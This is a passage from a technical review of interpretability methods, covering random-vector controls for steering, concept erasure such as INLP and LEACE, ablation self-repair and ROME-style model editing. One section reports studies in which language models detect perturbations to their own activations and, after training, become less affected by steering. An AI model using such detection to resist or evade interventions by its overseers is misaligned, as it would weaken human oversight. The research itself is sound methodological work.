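Vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, describe how small changes to an early layer barely affect later layers until the changes pass a certain size. The most sensitive directions they tried affected the output up to about 70 times as much as the least sensitive.

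Real activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, whereas a random vector spreads its length evenly over all of them. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) built a control that accounts for this in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. They generated artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and used the difference between two of them as the random vector. These vectors changed GPT-2's predictions more than ordinary random vectors of equal length.

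This control largely resolved an earlier puzzle about sparse autoencoders, which are networks that approximate an activation as a combination of a few directions. Replacing GPT-2's activations with these approximations had changed its output far more than random errors of the same size, which researchers had called pathological. Compared with the effect of the covariance-matched vectors, the effect of the approximations looked roughly normal, although the match varied by layer. Similarly, a vector built from theory-of-mind prompts could do more harm than an ordinary random vector simply because it comes from real activations.

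Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim use a control even closer to a real steering vector. They average the differences in activations between 30 pairs of texts, as researchers do to build a steering vector, but they pair the texts at random, so the pairs have no concept in common.

### How much of the effect belongs to the chosen direction

Another approach is to match the disturbance instead of the length. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measure disturbance by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved. For a small intervention of strength c along v,

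KL ≈ ½c²vᵀFv

The matrix F describes how sensitive the output is to small changes in the activations. Vectors of equal length can have different values of vᵀFv, so Luo and colleagues adjusted the strength of every vector until the KL divergence on unrelated prompts was between 0.09 and 0.11.

One study tested a vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users' mistakes. On 128 questions, the vector raised the logit margin for the desired answer by 4.23 on average. The study compared this vector with 320 vectors of each of three kinds.

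| Comparison vectors | 95th percentile of effect | Number that beat the chosen vector | Spread of cosines with the chosen vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random in all dimensions | 2.35 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Random within the eight main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Built from the same pairs, with signs flipped at random | 4.12 | 4 | 0.58 |

Luo and colleagues had set a significance threshold of 1% in advance. The chosen vector passed the first two comparisons and narrowly failed the third.

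That failure is hard to interpret because flipping signs at random leaves part of the original vector in place, sometimes pointing backwards, and rescaling magnifies that part. The same thing may have happened with Yuan and Vlachos's shuffled labels. The leftover part is large when most of the pairs' differences lie along one line. A quarter of the sign-flipped vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the chosen vector, and all four that beat it had cosines above 0.8. Using more pairs doesn't help, because the leftover part and the vector's total length shrink at the same rate.

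The first comparison gives an estimate of how much the disturbance contributes on its own. Vectors random in all dimensions raised the margin by 1.12 on average, or 26.5% of the chosen vector's effect, though they were as likely to point slightly away from it as towards it. Reversing the chosen vector gives a lower estimate. The chosen vector raised the margin by 4.23, and the reversed vector lowered it by 3.90. If disturbance affects the margin equally whatever the vector's sign, it contributes (4.23 − 3.90)/2, or about 4% of the effect. The estimates may differ because a random vector usually has to be longer to disturb the output as much as the chosen one. On either estimate, most of the chosen vector's effect depends on its direction.

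The effect doesn't depend on this exact direction, though. Among the 960 vectors, those with a cosine similarity near 0.3 to the chosen vector had 73% of its effect, and those near 0.5 had 85%. Beating random vectors is therefore poor evidence that a researcher has found the one direction that carries an ability. Luo and colleagues measured this for only one behaviour, at one layer of one model.

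They also tested Qwen3-14B and a DeepSeek model on 64 new facts, using prompts in which the user was wrong and matching prompts in which the user was right, with two ways of scoring. The vectors raised the score for contradicting a mistaken user in all four combinations of model and scoring method. In three of them, the vectors also lowered the score for agreeing with a user who was right, so they seem to have made the models more contrary rather than more accurate.

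### Strength curves

A result at a single steering strength could reflect a mild effect on the model, a collapse of its output, or anything in between. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama-3.1-8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. As the strength grew, the target behaviour increased up to a low or moderate strength and then declined, while the coherence and relevance of the model's text fell throughout. General damage is therefore enough to explain a loss of some ability at strengths past that peak.

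A removal experiment should report the target score and the control scores at every intervention strength tested. If the intervention is specific, the target score will fall sharply over some range of strengths while the control scores barely change. General damage makes them fall together. Repeating the measurements at the same strengths with random vectors shows where general damage begins.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, drew such curves for 23 ways of controlling two Gemma-2 models, using 15 measures. Side effects generally grew with the intended effect. Any steering method that produced more of the target behaviour than a written instruction also caused more side effects overall. Some weak interventions improved unrelated scores, and reversing the vector removed or reversed those gains. So a side effect isn't always damage and sometimes comes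 from what the vector encodes.

### Control tasks of equal difficulty

Control tasks are only useful if damage would show up in their scores. In an invented example, the average margin for the right answer is one standard deviation above zero on the target task and three above zero on the control task, so the model scores 84% and 99.9%. If general damage lowers both margins by one standard deviation, the target score falls to 50%, which is chance, while the control score falls only to 97.7%. The result looks like a selective removal even though both margins fell by the same amount.

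A model can still answer very easy questions under severe interference, so a researcher who relied on them would miss a lot of damage. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) showed models two sentences and asked, for example, which was about animals. While Llama-3.1-8B processed one of the sentences, they set a random 46% of the numbers in its attention and feed-forward outputs to zero and scaled up the rest. The model still answered at least 95% of the questions correctly, though it could often have done so by elimination because the other sentence was intact.

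A good control task has about the same baseline accuracy as the target task, the same number of options and the same answer labels, and needs a similar amount of reasoning. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four models towards and away from seven behaviours, choosing strengths that kept the estimated loss on three multiple-choice benchmarks within a fixed limit. When the limit was three percentage points, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems, fell by 10.2 points on average. Steering may do more harm when a model has to write out its working, since an early mistake can make later steps wrong.

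### Double dissociation

Differences in difficulty matter less if the experiment has two interventions and two tasks. In a double dissociation, intervention A harms task 1 but not task 2, and intervention B harms task 2 but not task 1. Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term in neuropsychology in 1955. In a well-known example, the patient H.M. could repeat a short list of digits normally but could not form lasting memories, while the patient K.F. could repeat only one or two digits but learned new material well.

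Suppose two tasks depend on a single resource, and losing more of it always makes both scores worse. If intervention A lowers the score on task 1 more than intervention B does, A must have destroyed more of the resource, so it should also lower the score on task 2 more. If B lowers the score on task 2 more instead, that rules out a single resource, no matter how much the tasks differ in difficulty.

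A double dissociation, in which one intervention impairs one task more and a second impairs another task more, doesn't show that the two tasks use separate parts of the model. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), David Plaut examined a neural network that read words aloud by way of their meaning. Some damage impaired abstract words more and other damage impaired concrete words more, although no part of the network was dedicated to either. Lesions of the same size also varied considerably in their effects. A researcher who tries hundreds of attention heads will find some pairs that show a double dissociation by chance, and should confirm them on new questions.

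Response bias is a more serious problem on belief stories. Adding a vector that pushes answers towards reality in one test, and subtracting it in another, can produce a perfect double dissociation between false-belief and true-belief stories without destroying any capability. Measuring sensitivity (d′ or AUC) instead of accuracy avoids this.

Steele and colleagues' deletions of the belief router and the reality router form a double dissociation, meaning that each deletion impaired an ability the other spared. This rules out general damage, but the deletions may still have removed only a selection step.

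### Side effects on other behaviours

A researcher who runs only one or two control tasks may miss the damage. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models with about 50 vectors each, at five strengths, and had another language model rate every reply for 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. Between 33% and 50% of the possible side effects were statistically significant, or 22 to 33 per vector. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random vectors changed the ratings by about 0.007. The strengths were low enough to keep the text coherent, so these side effects come mostly from what the vectors encode.

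One trade-off, between elaborate and terse replies, accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects. An intervention meant to remove one ability could therefore make replies terser and lower scores on any test where the model needs to write out its reasoning. Side effects also often depended on which behavior was steered. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more, but steering it towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. So even if removing one ability leaves a second intact, removing the second may still damage the first, and this needs a separate test.

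In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested how steering a model's style affects its general knowledge. They used an automatic steering tool to give two Llama models 14 styles while the models answered 171 exam questions. Accuracy fell from 64% to 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 86% to 73% in the 70-billion-parameter model. In the smaller model, accuracy was 61% with a concise style but 25% with an educational style, no better than guessing among four options. Some of the drop may be due to formatting, since answers without the required tag counted as wrong. The study compared steering with prompting and with no steering, but not with random changes, so it can't separate the effect of a particular style from the effect of any interference with the model.

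### What an average hides

An intervention can lower an average score while improving the model's performance on many items. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama-2-7B-chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviour and personality. The average shift was in the intended direction, but the shift was in the wrong direction for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets. If the shifts were normally distributed, a share of one third would imply a standard deviation about 2.3 times the average shift.

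Luo and colleagues also found reversals. Their vector raised the margin by 4.23 on average but lowered it by at least 1.5 on at least seven of the 128 questions.

If subtracting a vector lowers most theory-of-mind margins but raises a third of them, it has not removed whatever the model uses to answer those questions. The items whose margins rise can help explain what the vector does. If the right answer to most of them is option b, for example, the vector probably contains a preference for a letter. Researchers should therefore publish the spread of effects and the share of reversals, broken down by wording, answer position and kind of story.

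### Why "no significant effect" is weak evidence

Papers often claim that an intervention is selective because it had no significant effect on other abilities. A small or noisy test will usually show no significant effect whether or not there is damage. In Raj's experiment, accuracy on GSM8K fell by ten points on average, but 42 of the 56 individual confidence intervals included zero, because each test had only 64 questions. If steering changes whether the model is right on a quarter of the questions, the difference between two scores on 64 questions has a standard error of about 6 points, so a ten-point fall would not be significant.

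In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) deleted a direction from the activations of three models for a purpose unrelated to theory of mind. The score on one theory-of-mind test fell by 1.43 points (p = .539), and they concluded that theory of mind was intact.

The precision of the result can be calculated from its p-value. If the test statistic is approximately normal, a two-sided p of .539 corresponds to a z of 0.614, so the standard error is 1.43/0.614 = 2.33 points. The 95% confidence interval is −1.43 ± 1.96 × 2.33, or −6.0 to +3.1, so the data are compatible with a loss of six points. A second theory-of-mind test changed by +0.17 points with p = .866, which gives a much narrower interval of −1.8 to +2.1. This second result supports their conclusion better.

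Equivalence testing can show that a change is too small to matter. The researcher decides how large a change would matter, say 3 points, and then tests two hypotheses, that the true change is −3 or lower and that it is +3 or higher. Rejecting both shows that the change is smaller than 3 points in either direction. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −3 and +3.

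| Test in Kim and colleagues' study | Change | 90% interval | Within ±3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First theory-of-mind test | −1.43 | −5.3 to +2.4 | Not shown |
| Second theory-of-mind test | +0.17 | −1.5 to +1.8 | Yes |

If only losses matter, the lower confidence bound is enough. Raj's selection rule accepts a vector only if the lower bound for each benchmark stays above the permitted loss. Failing such a test doesn't prove harm. When the permitted loss was one point, only 9 of 24 vectors passed on new questions, which Raj attributes partly to sample size. If steering changes 5% of 1,500 answers from right to wrong or wrong to right, the lower bound is about one point below zero even when overall accuracy stays the same.

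A related mistake is to conclude that the effect was selective because the target score fell significantly and the control score did not. A claim of selectivity needs a test of the difference between the two falls. Suppose the target falls by 6 points and the control by 3.5, each with a standard error of 2.5. The p-values are .016 and .16. But the difference between the falls is 2.5 points, with a standard error of 3.5 if the tests are independent, which gives a p-value of .48.

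### Can a model tell that its activations have been disturbed?

A disturbed model might also change its answers because it detects the disturbance, for example by becoming more cautious. Fornasiere and colleagues tested whether models can detect it. They disturbed the activations on one of two sentences, either by setting randomly chosen values to zero or by adding random noise, and asked eight models which sentence had been disturbed. Every model reached about 80% accuracy or more at some strength of disturbance, and most reached 100%.

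At strengths where the models could already detect the disturbance, they still got at least 95% of the simple questions about content right, so they weren't just choosing the disturbed sentence whatever the question. Given a single undisturbed sentence, no model reported a disturbance more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest strengths tested, most models reported added noise at least 95.9% of the time.

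A model can detect an intervention without resisting it. *Steering Awareness* (2025) trained seven models to report steering, and they recognised up to 95.5% of vectors for concepts not used in that training. On a test of factual questions, steering affected them 4 to 25 percentage points more than it had before this training.

Both studies asked the models about the disturbance, so neither shows that a model reacts to one unprompted during an ordinary test. If a model did react, a matched random vector would control for the reaction only if the model could detect it as easily as the chosen vector. Researchers can check this by applying each vector in turn and asking the model whether anything has disturbed its activations.

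## What does concept erasure guarantee, and what can survive it?

Deleting one direction from a model's activations may leave the same property readable from another direction. Concept erasure prevents every classifier in a stated class from reading the property, and for linear classifiers this guarantee is a theorem. But a language model is nonlinear and can still use later layers and other token positions after the erasure, so a property that no linear probe can read may still affect the answer.

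### Iterative nullspace projection

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. The researcher trains a linear classifier to predict the property, then deletes the direction of the classifier's weights from every activation, which makes that classifier useless. A new classifier may still predict the property from what is left, so the researcher repeats both steps until no new classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

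Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection to word vectors that encoded gender associations. A linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a neural network with one hidden layer still predicted it with 85.0% accuracy.

An invented example shows why one round of INLP is rarely enough. Suppose each activation has two numbers, h₁ and h₂, which average zero, have variances of 4 and 1, and are uncorrelated over the whole dataset. The average activations with and without the property differ by v = (1, 1). A least-squares classifier gives more weight to the less variable number, so its weights point along (1, 4). After INLP deletes that direction, the two averages are still 0.73 apart, and a second classifier can use the difference. A second round deletes the only remaining dimension, so erasing one property has removed all the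 information in the activations.

Deleting v itself would have made the averages equal in one step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compared a single deletion of this kind with 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors. The single deletion hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours.

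### The LEACE theorem and formula

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that equal averages are exactly what linear erasure requires. For a property with a fixed set of values, these statements are equivalent:

- No linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, whichever convex loss the researcher uses.
- The average activation is the same for every value of the property.
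- Every number in the activation has zero covariance with the property.

A constant predictor gives every example the same probabilities. The convex losses include log loss, the usual loss for training probes.

Replacing each activation with its class average never raises a linear predictor's expected loss if the loss is convex (Jensen's inequality). If the classes share one average, this replacement makes all the activations identical, so a linear predictor can do no better than a constant one. For the converse, suppose a logistic probe has weights that are all zero and outputs the property's base rate. The slope of its log loss with respect to the weights is minus the covariance between the activations and the property. If the covariance isn't zero, a small change in the weights lowers the loss, so a linear predictor can beat the constant one.

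Many transformations make the covariance zero. Least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, is the one that changes the activations least on average:

h becomes h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

The formula takes the difference between h and the average activation, μ. The matrix W "whitens" this difference, rescaling and rotating it so that activations vary equally in all directions. P keeps only the part along directions that covary with the property, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. The formula then subtracts the result from h.

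If the property has two values, the formula becomes

h becomes h − v · [vᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [vᵀΣ⁻¹v]

where v is again the difference between the averages and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations (assumed invertible). LEACE therefore subtracts a multiple of the same vector as ordinary directional deletion, but chooses the multiple differently. In the example above, ordinary deletion subtracts 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂ from both numbers, while LEACE subtracts 0.2h₁ + 0.8h₂. Both make the averages equal. The mean squared change is 2.5 with ordinary deletion and 1.6 with LEACE, which relies less on the number that varies a lot for other reasons.

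The guarantee holds only for the data used to fit the erasure formula. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an optimally trained linear probe must score an AUC of exactly 50% on that data after erasure. Because this result only confirms the algebra, researchers need new examples to test the erasure.

### A property with zero covariance

Suppose an early layer's activations contain two independent numbers, h₁ and h₂, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. h₁ is +1 if Noor saw the oat milk swapped for almond milk and −1 if she didn't. h₂ is +1 if a statement says that the pitcher contains almond milk and −1 if it says oat milk. Noor believes the statement if the product h₁h₂ is +1 and doesn't if it is −1.

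| Noor saw the swap (h₁) | Statement names almond milk (h₂) | Noor believes it (h₁h₂) |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |

The average activation is (0, 0) both for statements Noor believes and for statements she doesn't. The covariance of h₁ with the product h₁h₂ is the average of h₁ × h₁h₂, which equals the average of h₂, which is zero. The same holds for h₂. P is therefore zero, so LEACE leaves every activation unchanged, even though multiplying h₁ by h₂ recovers Noor's belief perfectly.

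A language model's feed-forward layers can easily do the equivalent of this multiplication. On these four cases,

h₁h₂ = max(0, h₁ + h₂) + max(0, −h₁ − h₂) − 1

so two simple hidden units are enough. A researcher who applied LEACE at this layer could truthfully report that no linear probe improves on a constant predictor's log loss, and the next layer could still work out the belief.

The example also shows that the theorem applies to expected loss rather than accuracy. The linear rule "answer +1 if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1" gets three of the four cases right, while a constant answer gets two. The theorem still holds because any linear score that separates those three cases incurs enough extra loss on the fourth to cancel the reduction on the other three.

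### Nonlinear erasure and its cost

*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extended the theorem from linear to polynomial predictors. To block quadratic predictors, a researcher must make both the averages and the covariances of the activations equal across classes. In the Noor example, h₁ and h₂ are perfectly correlated for statements she believes and perfectly anticorrelated for the rest, so a quadratic predictor can tell the two groups apart.

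Quirke and Belrose's exact method for quadratic erasure, QLEACE, transforms each class differently, which can introduce new information about the class. When they trained modern image classifiers on data erased this way, the models learned slowly for about 16 passes through the data, but then their loss fell below that of models trained on the original images. They call this "backfiring". A variant that treats every class alike avoids the problem but leaves some quadratic information behind. They conclude that known methods of quadratic erasure are unreliable.

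Other methods aim to block every classifier. Earlier attempts often computed many nonlinear features of the activations and then erased the property linearly from those features. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains that a classifier that is nonlinear in those features can still recover the property. The paper's method trains a series of networks to reduce a measure of dependence that reaches zero only when the activations and the property are statistically independent. Erasure reduced performance on other tasks less when the representations came from more capable language models, which seem to represent different properties more separately.

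In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train one network to compress an activation into a code and another to rebuild the activation from the code plus the property's value. If the rebuilding is perfect and the code is independent of the property, no other code independent of the property can keep more information about the activation. The proof assumes that the property is independent of everything else the activation encodes, and ordinary training does not guarantee perfect rebuilding or an independent code. In their experiments, the method hid gender in biographies while preserving information about profession better than Akbari and colleagues' method.

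Nonlinear erasure can cause only a small measured drop in accuracy on the main task. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) reports that, on one dataset, classifiers recovered a two-valued property with 88.0% accuracy from the original vectors and 84.5% after LEACE. Two nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, brought this down to 53.7%, close to chance, while accuracy on the main task fell from 75.8% to 73.9%.

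When an ability combines several facts, the damage from erasing it can't always be small. In the Noor example, a code that is independent of her belief has to merge each believed case with a disbelieved one. Unless it merges all four cases, it must either keep what Noor saw and discard what the statement says, or do the reverse. Completely erasing the belief therefore destroys at least one of the facts it depends on, which other tasks may need.

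Belrose and colleagues conjecture that stopping every nonlinear classifier from detecting a property, without destroying other information, is intractable unless the researcher knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could encode the property cryptographically, and erasing it would be at least as hard as decoding it.

### Amnesic probing

A probe can find a property that the model doesn't use, so *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) erased properties with INLP and measured the effect on the model's own task. The paper tested BERT, an early language model that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. In one experiment, BERT received a full sentence and had to name each word in it, and it got 94% right before the erasure. For comparison, the researchers also deleted as many random directions as INLP had removed.

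| Erased property | Directions deleted | Accuracy after erasure | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Named-entity type | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Across the six properties tested, how accurately a probe could read a property was almost unrelated to how much erasing it mattered. For example, a probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet erasing that information did no harm.

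The result for parts of speech is fairly convincing, because random deletion did much less damage than erasure. The result for grammatical relations is not convincing, although Elazar and colleagues count these relations as important for word prediction. INLP deleted nearly all of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and random deletion alone cut accuracy to 12.3%. When BERT had to guess hidden words, accuracy was 4.67% in both the erased and random conditions.

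Elazar and colleagues also gave the erased labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained its output layer. If INLP had removed only the labels, this should have restored performance. Accuracy rose to 97.3% with the 12 parts of speech but reached only 73.8% with grammatical relations, so INLP had also removed other useful information.

Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment with both methods. INLP deleted 360 dimensions without fully erasing the property, while LEACE needed to delete only 17. INLP did the most harm at layer 6, whereas LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and the most at layer 11. Much of the earlier layers' apparent dependence on parts of speech may therefore have come from INLP also deleting unrelated information.

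### Erasing a correlated property

Erasure can also remove features that are merely correlated with the target property. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proved that a probe may rely on such features even when the property's own features separate the classes perfectly. A standard probe maximizes the margin between classes. If a correlated feature helps separate the examples nearest the boundary, using it widens the margin, and INLP then deletes part of that feature.

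To test this, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers that did not use the property being erased, so a correct erasure should not have affected them. One classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the property to erase was negation, the presence of words such as "nobody" and "never". Whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data given to INLP, repeated projection eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. Amnesic probing would have led to the wrong conclusion that the classifier depended on negation.

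LEACE does not train a probe, but it still erases correlated information, because it relies on a difference of means, as most steering vectors do. He and colleagues show that this conflict is unavoidable when a task and a property are associated. Let m₁ and m₀ be the average activations in the two task classes, and suppose that within each class the property makes no difference to the average. Let π₁ and π₀ be the shares of examples in the first task class with and without the property. The overall averages with and without the property then differ by

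(π₁ − π₀)(m₁ − m₀)

This is zero only if the property and the task are unrelated or m₁ equals m₀. If m₁ equals m₀, no linear classifier can do the task better than a constant prediction. So when the property and the task are related, erasing the property over the whole dataset must either destroy the linear information about the task or leave the property linearly readable within a task class.

He and colleagues found the second outcome in chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the property to be erased was the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for that condition. After LEACE, a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. They also tested a version of LEACE that equalises the averages within each diagnosis. With this version, linear classifiers regained most of the task accuracy they had lost under ordinary LEACE.

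Likewise, if only the false-belief stories contain "does not see", an erasure could remove information about negation, so the researcher should use negation equally often in true-belief and false-belief stories.

### Recomputing an erased property

Later layers can recompute a property that was erased at an earlier layer. Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time and trained new probes on the layers above. These probes lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy after an erasure in any of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points after an erasure in the upper layers.

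Erased information can become linearly decodable again almost immediately. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (Zhang, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) used LEACE to erase information about how spread out a galaxy looks from the activations of a model trained on astronomical data. One attention step later, a linear probe explained 90.9% of the variation in that property, compared with 91.2% without the erasure.

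This could happen in several ways. A later layer might turn leftover nonlinear information into a linear form, as in the Noor example. It might also recompute the property from its causes, since erasing Noor's belief does not erase the sentence saying that she was away. Attention might also copy the property from a position that the erasure missed. Elazar and colleagues did not apply their projection to BERT's special tokens, which mark the start and end of the text, so copies there would have survived. Zhang and colleagues do not claim to know which mechanism operated in their model.

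Erasing a concept at every position and layer rules out many of these routes. Belrose and colleagues call this concept scrubbing. They fit LEACE to the first layer, run the erased activations to the next layer, and fit it again there, because each erasure changes what later layers receive. When they scrubbed parts of speech from LLaMA-7B, its average loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while deleting random directions left it at 0.69.

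The result for Pythia-12B looks more like general damage. Its loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20 bits, which is higher than the 2.66 bits that a predictor using only token frequencies would score. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information could still have used those frequencies.

Belrose and colleagues' scrubbing erases the property from the input to each layer, but a layer could still compute the property and use it internally. For example, a feed-forward layer could compute Noor's belief from inputs that have zero covariance with it, then use the result to raise the logit of an answer before the next erasure. Scrubbing does prevent layers from passing the belief to one another in linear form, which should make it harder to use an ability that takes several steps.

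### Compensation after ablation

Researchers also try to remove abilities by ablating whole components, such as attention heads. This often changes the output by less than the component normally contributes, because other components change what they add. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model while it completed factual sentences. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late feed-forward layers that normally lower the leading answer's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

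In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found such self-repair after removing single attention heads, in several model families and on ordinary text. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Perhaps 30% of it came from normalisation, the step that rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so normalisation scales up what remains, including other contributions to the right answer.

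A component's importance depends on what else is present in the model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes removing a main circuit and then searching for components that mattered little before the removal but matter after it. Researchers who ablate components to remove an ability should run the same search, because an ability that survives may depend on components that a study of the intact model would miss.

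Not all compensation comes from a backup, however. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four models judge statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the answer. Instead of simply switching these off, the researchers varied the strength of their signal, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no difference between true and false) to −1 (reversed). They found that the contribution of a later component usually followed a straight line:

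E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of a component's contribution that doesn't depend on the main neurons, and γ measures how strongly the component responds to them. Of 81 later components, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero. For 52 of these, γ was negative, so the components worked against the main neurons even in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 components counterweights.

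Suppose a main neuron adds 10 to the margin for the right answer and a second component subtracts 4 in response, leaving 6. Removing the neuron's signal also stops the subtraction, so the margin falls by 6 instead of 10. No other component has taken over the neuron's function, although the smaller drop looks like a repair worth 4.

A backup counts against a claim of removal because the ability partly survives, whereas a released counterweight only means that the ablation had a smaller effect than the neuron's own contribution suggested. Ahmad and colleagues chose their 81 components for their connection to words about truth, so the proportion of counterweights may differ for other abilities. They found the same pattern in a well-studied grammatical circuit in GPT-2, where all seven attention heads that followed the straight line were counterweights.

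### The case for linear erasure

These gaps limit what linear erasure can show about removal, but it is still a good way to test the narrower question of whether a model relies on information that is linearly readable at a given layer. LEACE removes exactly that information from the data it was fitted to, with the smallest average change possible for an affine transformation. If the model's performance then falls much further than it does after an equally large change elsewhere, the model probably used that information or something closely correlated with it. If performance holds up, the model may have recomputed the property or used a nonlinear form of it.

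A small change also makes the result easier to interpret. Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE with SAL, an older method that also blocks every linear classifier but makes larger changes. Scrubbing parts of speech raised LLaMA-7B's loss to 3.24 bits with SAL, compared with 1.73 with LEACE. If they had used only SAL, they would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

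Some evidence suggests that models keep much of the information they need in linear form, where linear erasure can remove it. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports that erasing syntax with LEACE harmed translation and the conversion of sentences into logical form, which both depend on syntax, but only slightly harmed the translation of single words, which does not. This supports the view that the models relied on linearly readable syntax. The paper also treats the failure of linear probes after the erasure as a sign that little syntax remained, but LEACE makes linear probes fail by design. Training a nonlinear probe on the same activations would have been a better test.

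## What do the standard scores for model editing leave untested?

Unlike concept erasure, which changes a model's activations, model editing changes its weights. The most studied editing methods replace one fact with another. Researchers usually check whether the model gives the new answer, whether it still gives that answer when they reword the question, and whether its other answers stay the same. An edit can pass all three checks and still leave the old fact in the model.

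### How ROME changes a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one weight matrix in one feed-forward layer. They treat this matrix, W, as a lookup table that takes a key k and returns a value Wk, which the layer adds to the residual stream. When GPT-2 reads "The Space Needle is in the city of", the key at the last token of "Space Needle" identifies the landmark, and the value helps later layers predict "Seattle".

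To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME averages the key over 50 short random openings placed before the name, which gives k\*. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" if the layer outputs it at that token. Finally, it changes the matrix:

W becomes W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Here C measures how keys vary and overlap in ordinary text. Multiplying the new matrix by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output moves in the same direction, but only by the fraction

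(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

This factor is 1 for k\* itself and close to 0 for a key that has little in common with it. A ROME edit therefore acts much like a steering vector that switches on when the name appears. The edit changes only one matrix, and the formula includes no step for finding the old answer elsewhere in the network.

MEMIT, the method in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), edits many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT share an objective, except that ROME forces the layer to output the new value exactly, while MEMIT only minimises the squared error. AlphaEdit, a later related method, adds a constraint meant to protect the model's other knowledge.

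### What the three scores measure

*Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) lists the usual scores:

- Reliability is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit.
- Generalizability is how often it gives the new answer to a paraphrase of that prompt.
- Locality is how often it keeps its old answers to unrelated prompts.

Meng and colleagues used ranking-based versions of these scores, which count an edit as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one. An edit that gives the new answer a probability of 45% and the old one 40% therefore succeeds, although the model would still often give the old answer when sampled. On GPT-2 XL, ROME succeeded on 100% of edited prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. The new answer led by an average of 98 percentage points on the edited prompts but 63 on the paraphrases.

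Locality scores depend heavily on which other prompts the researcher chooses. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-2 XL on the new fact, accuracy on randomly chosen facts fell only from 24.2% to 23.2%. But on similar subjects that shared the old answer, such as other landmarks in Seattle, the share of prompts where the model ranked the correct answer above the new one fell from 78.1% to 40.4%. With ROME, it fell only to 75.4%.

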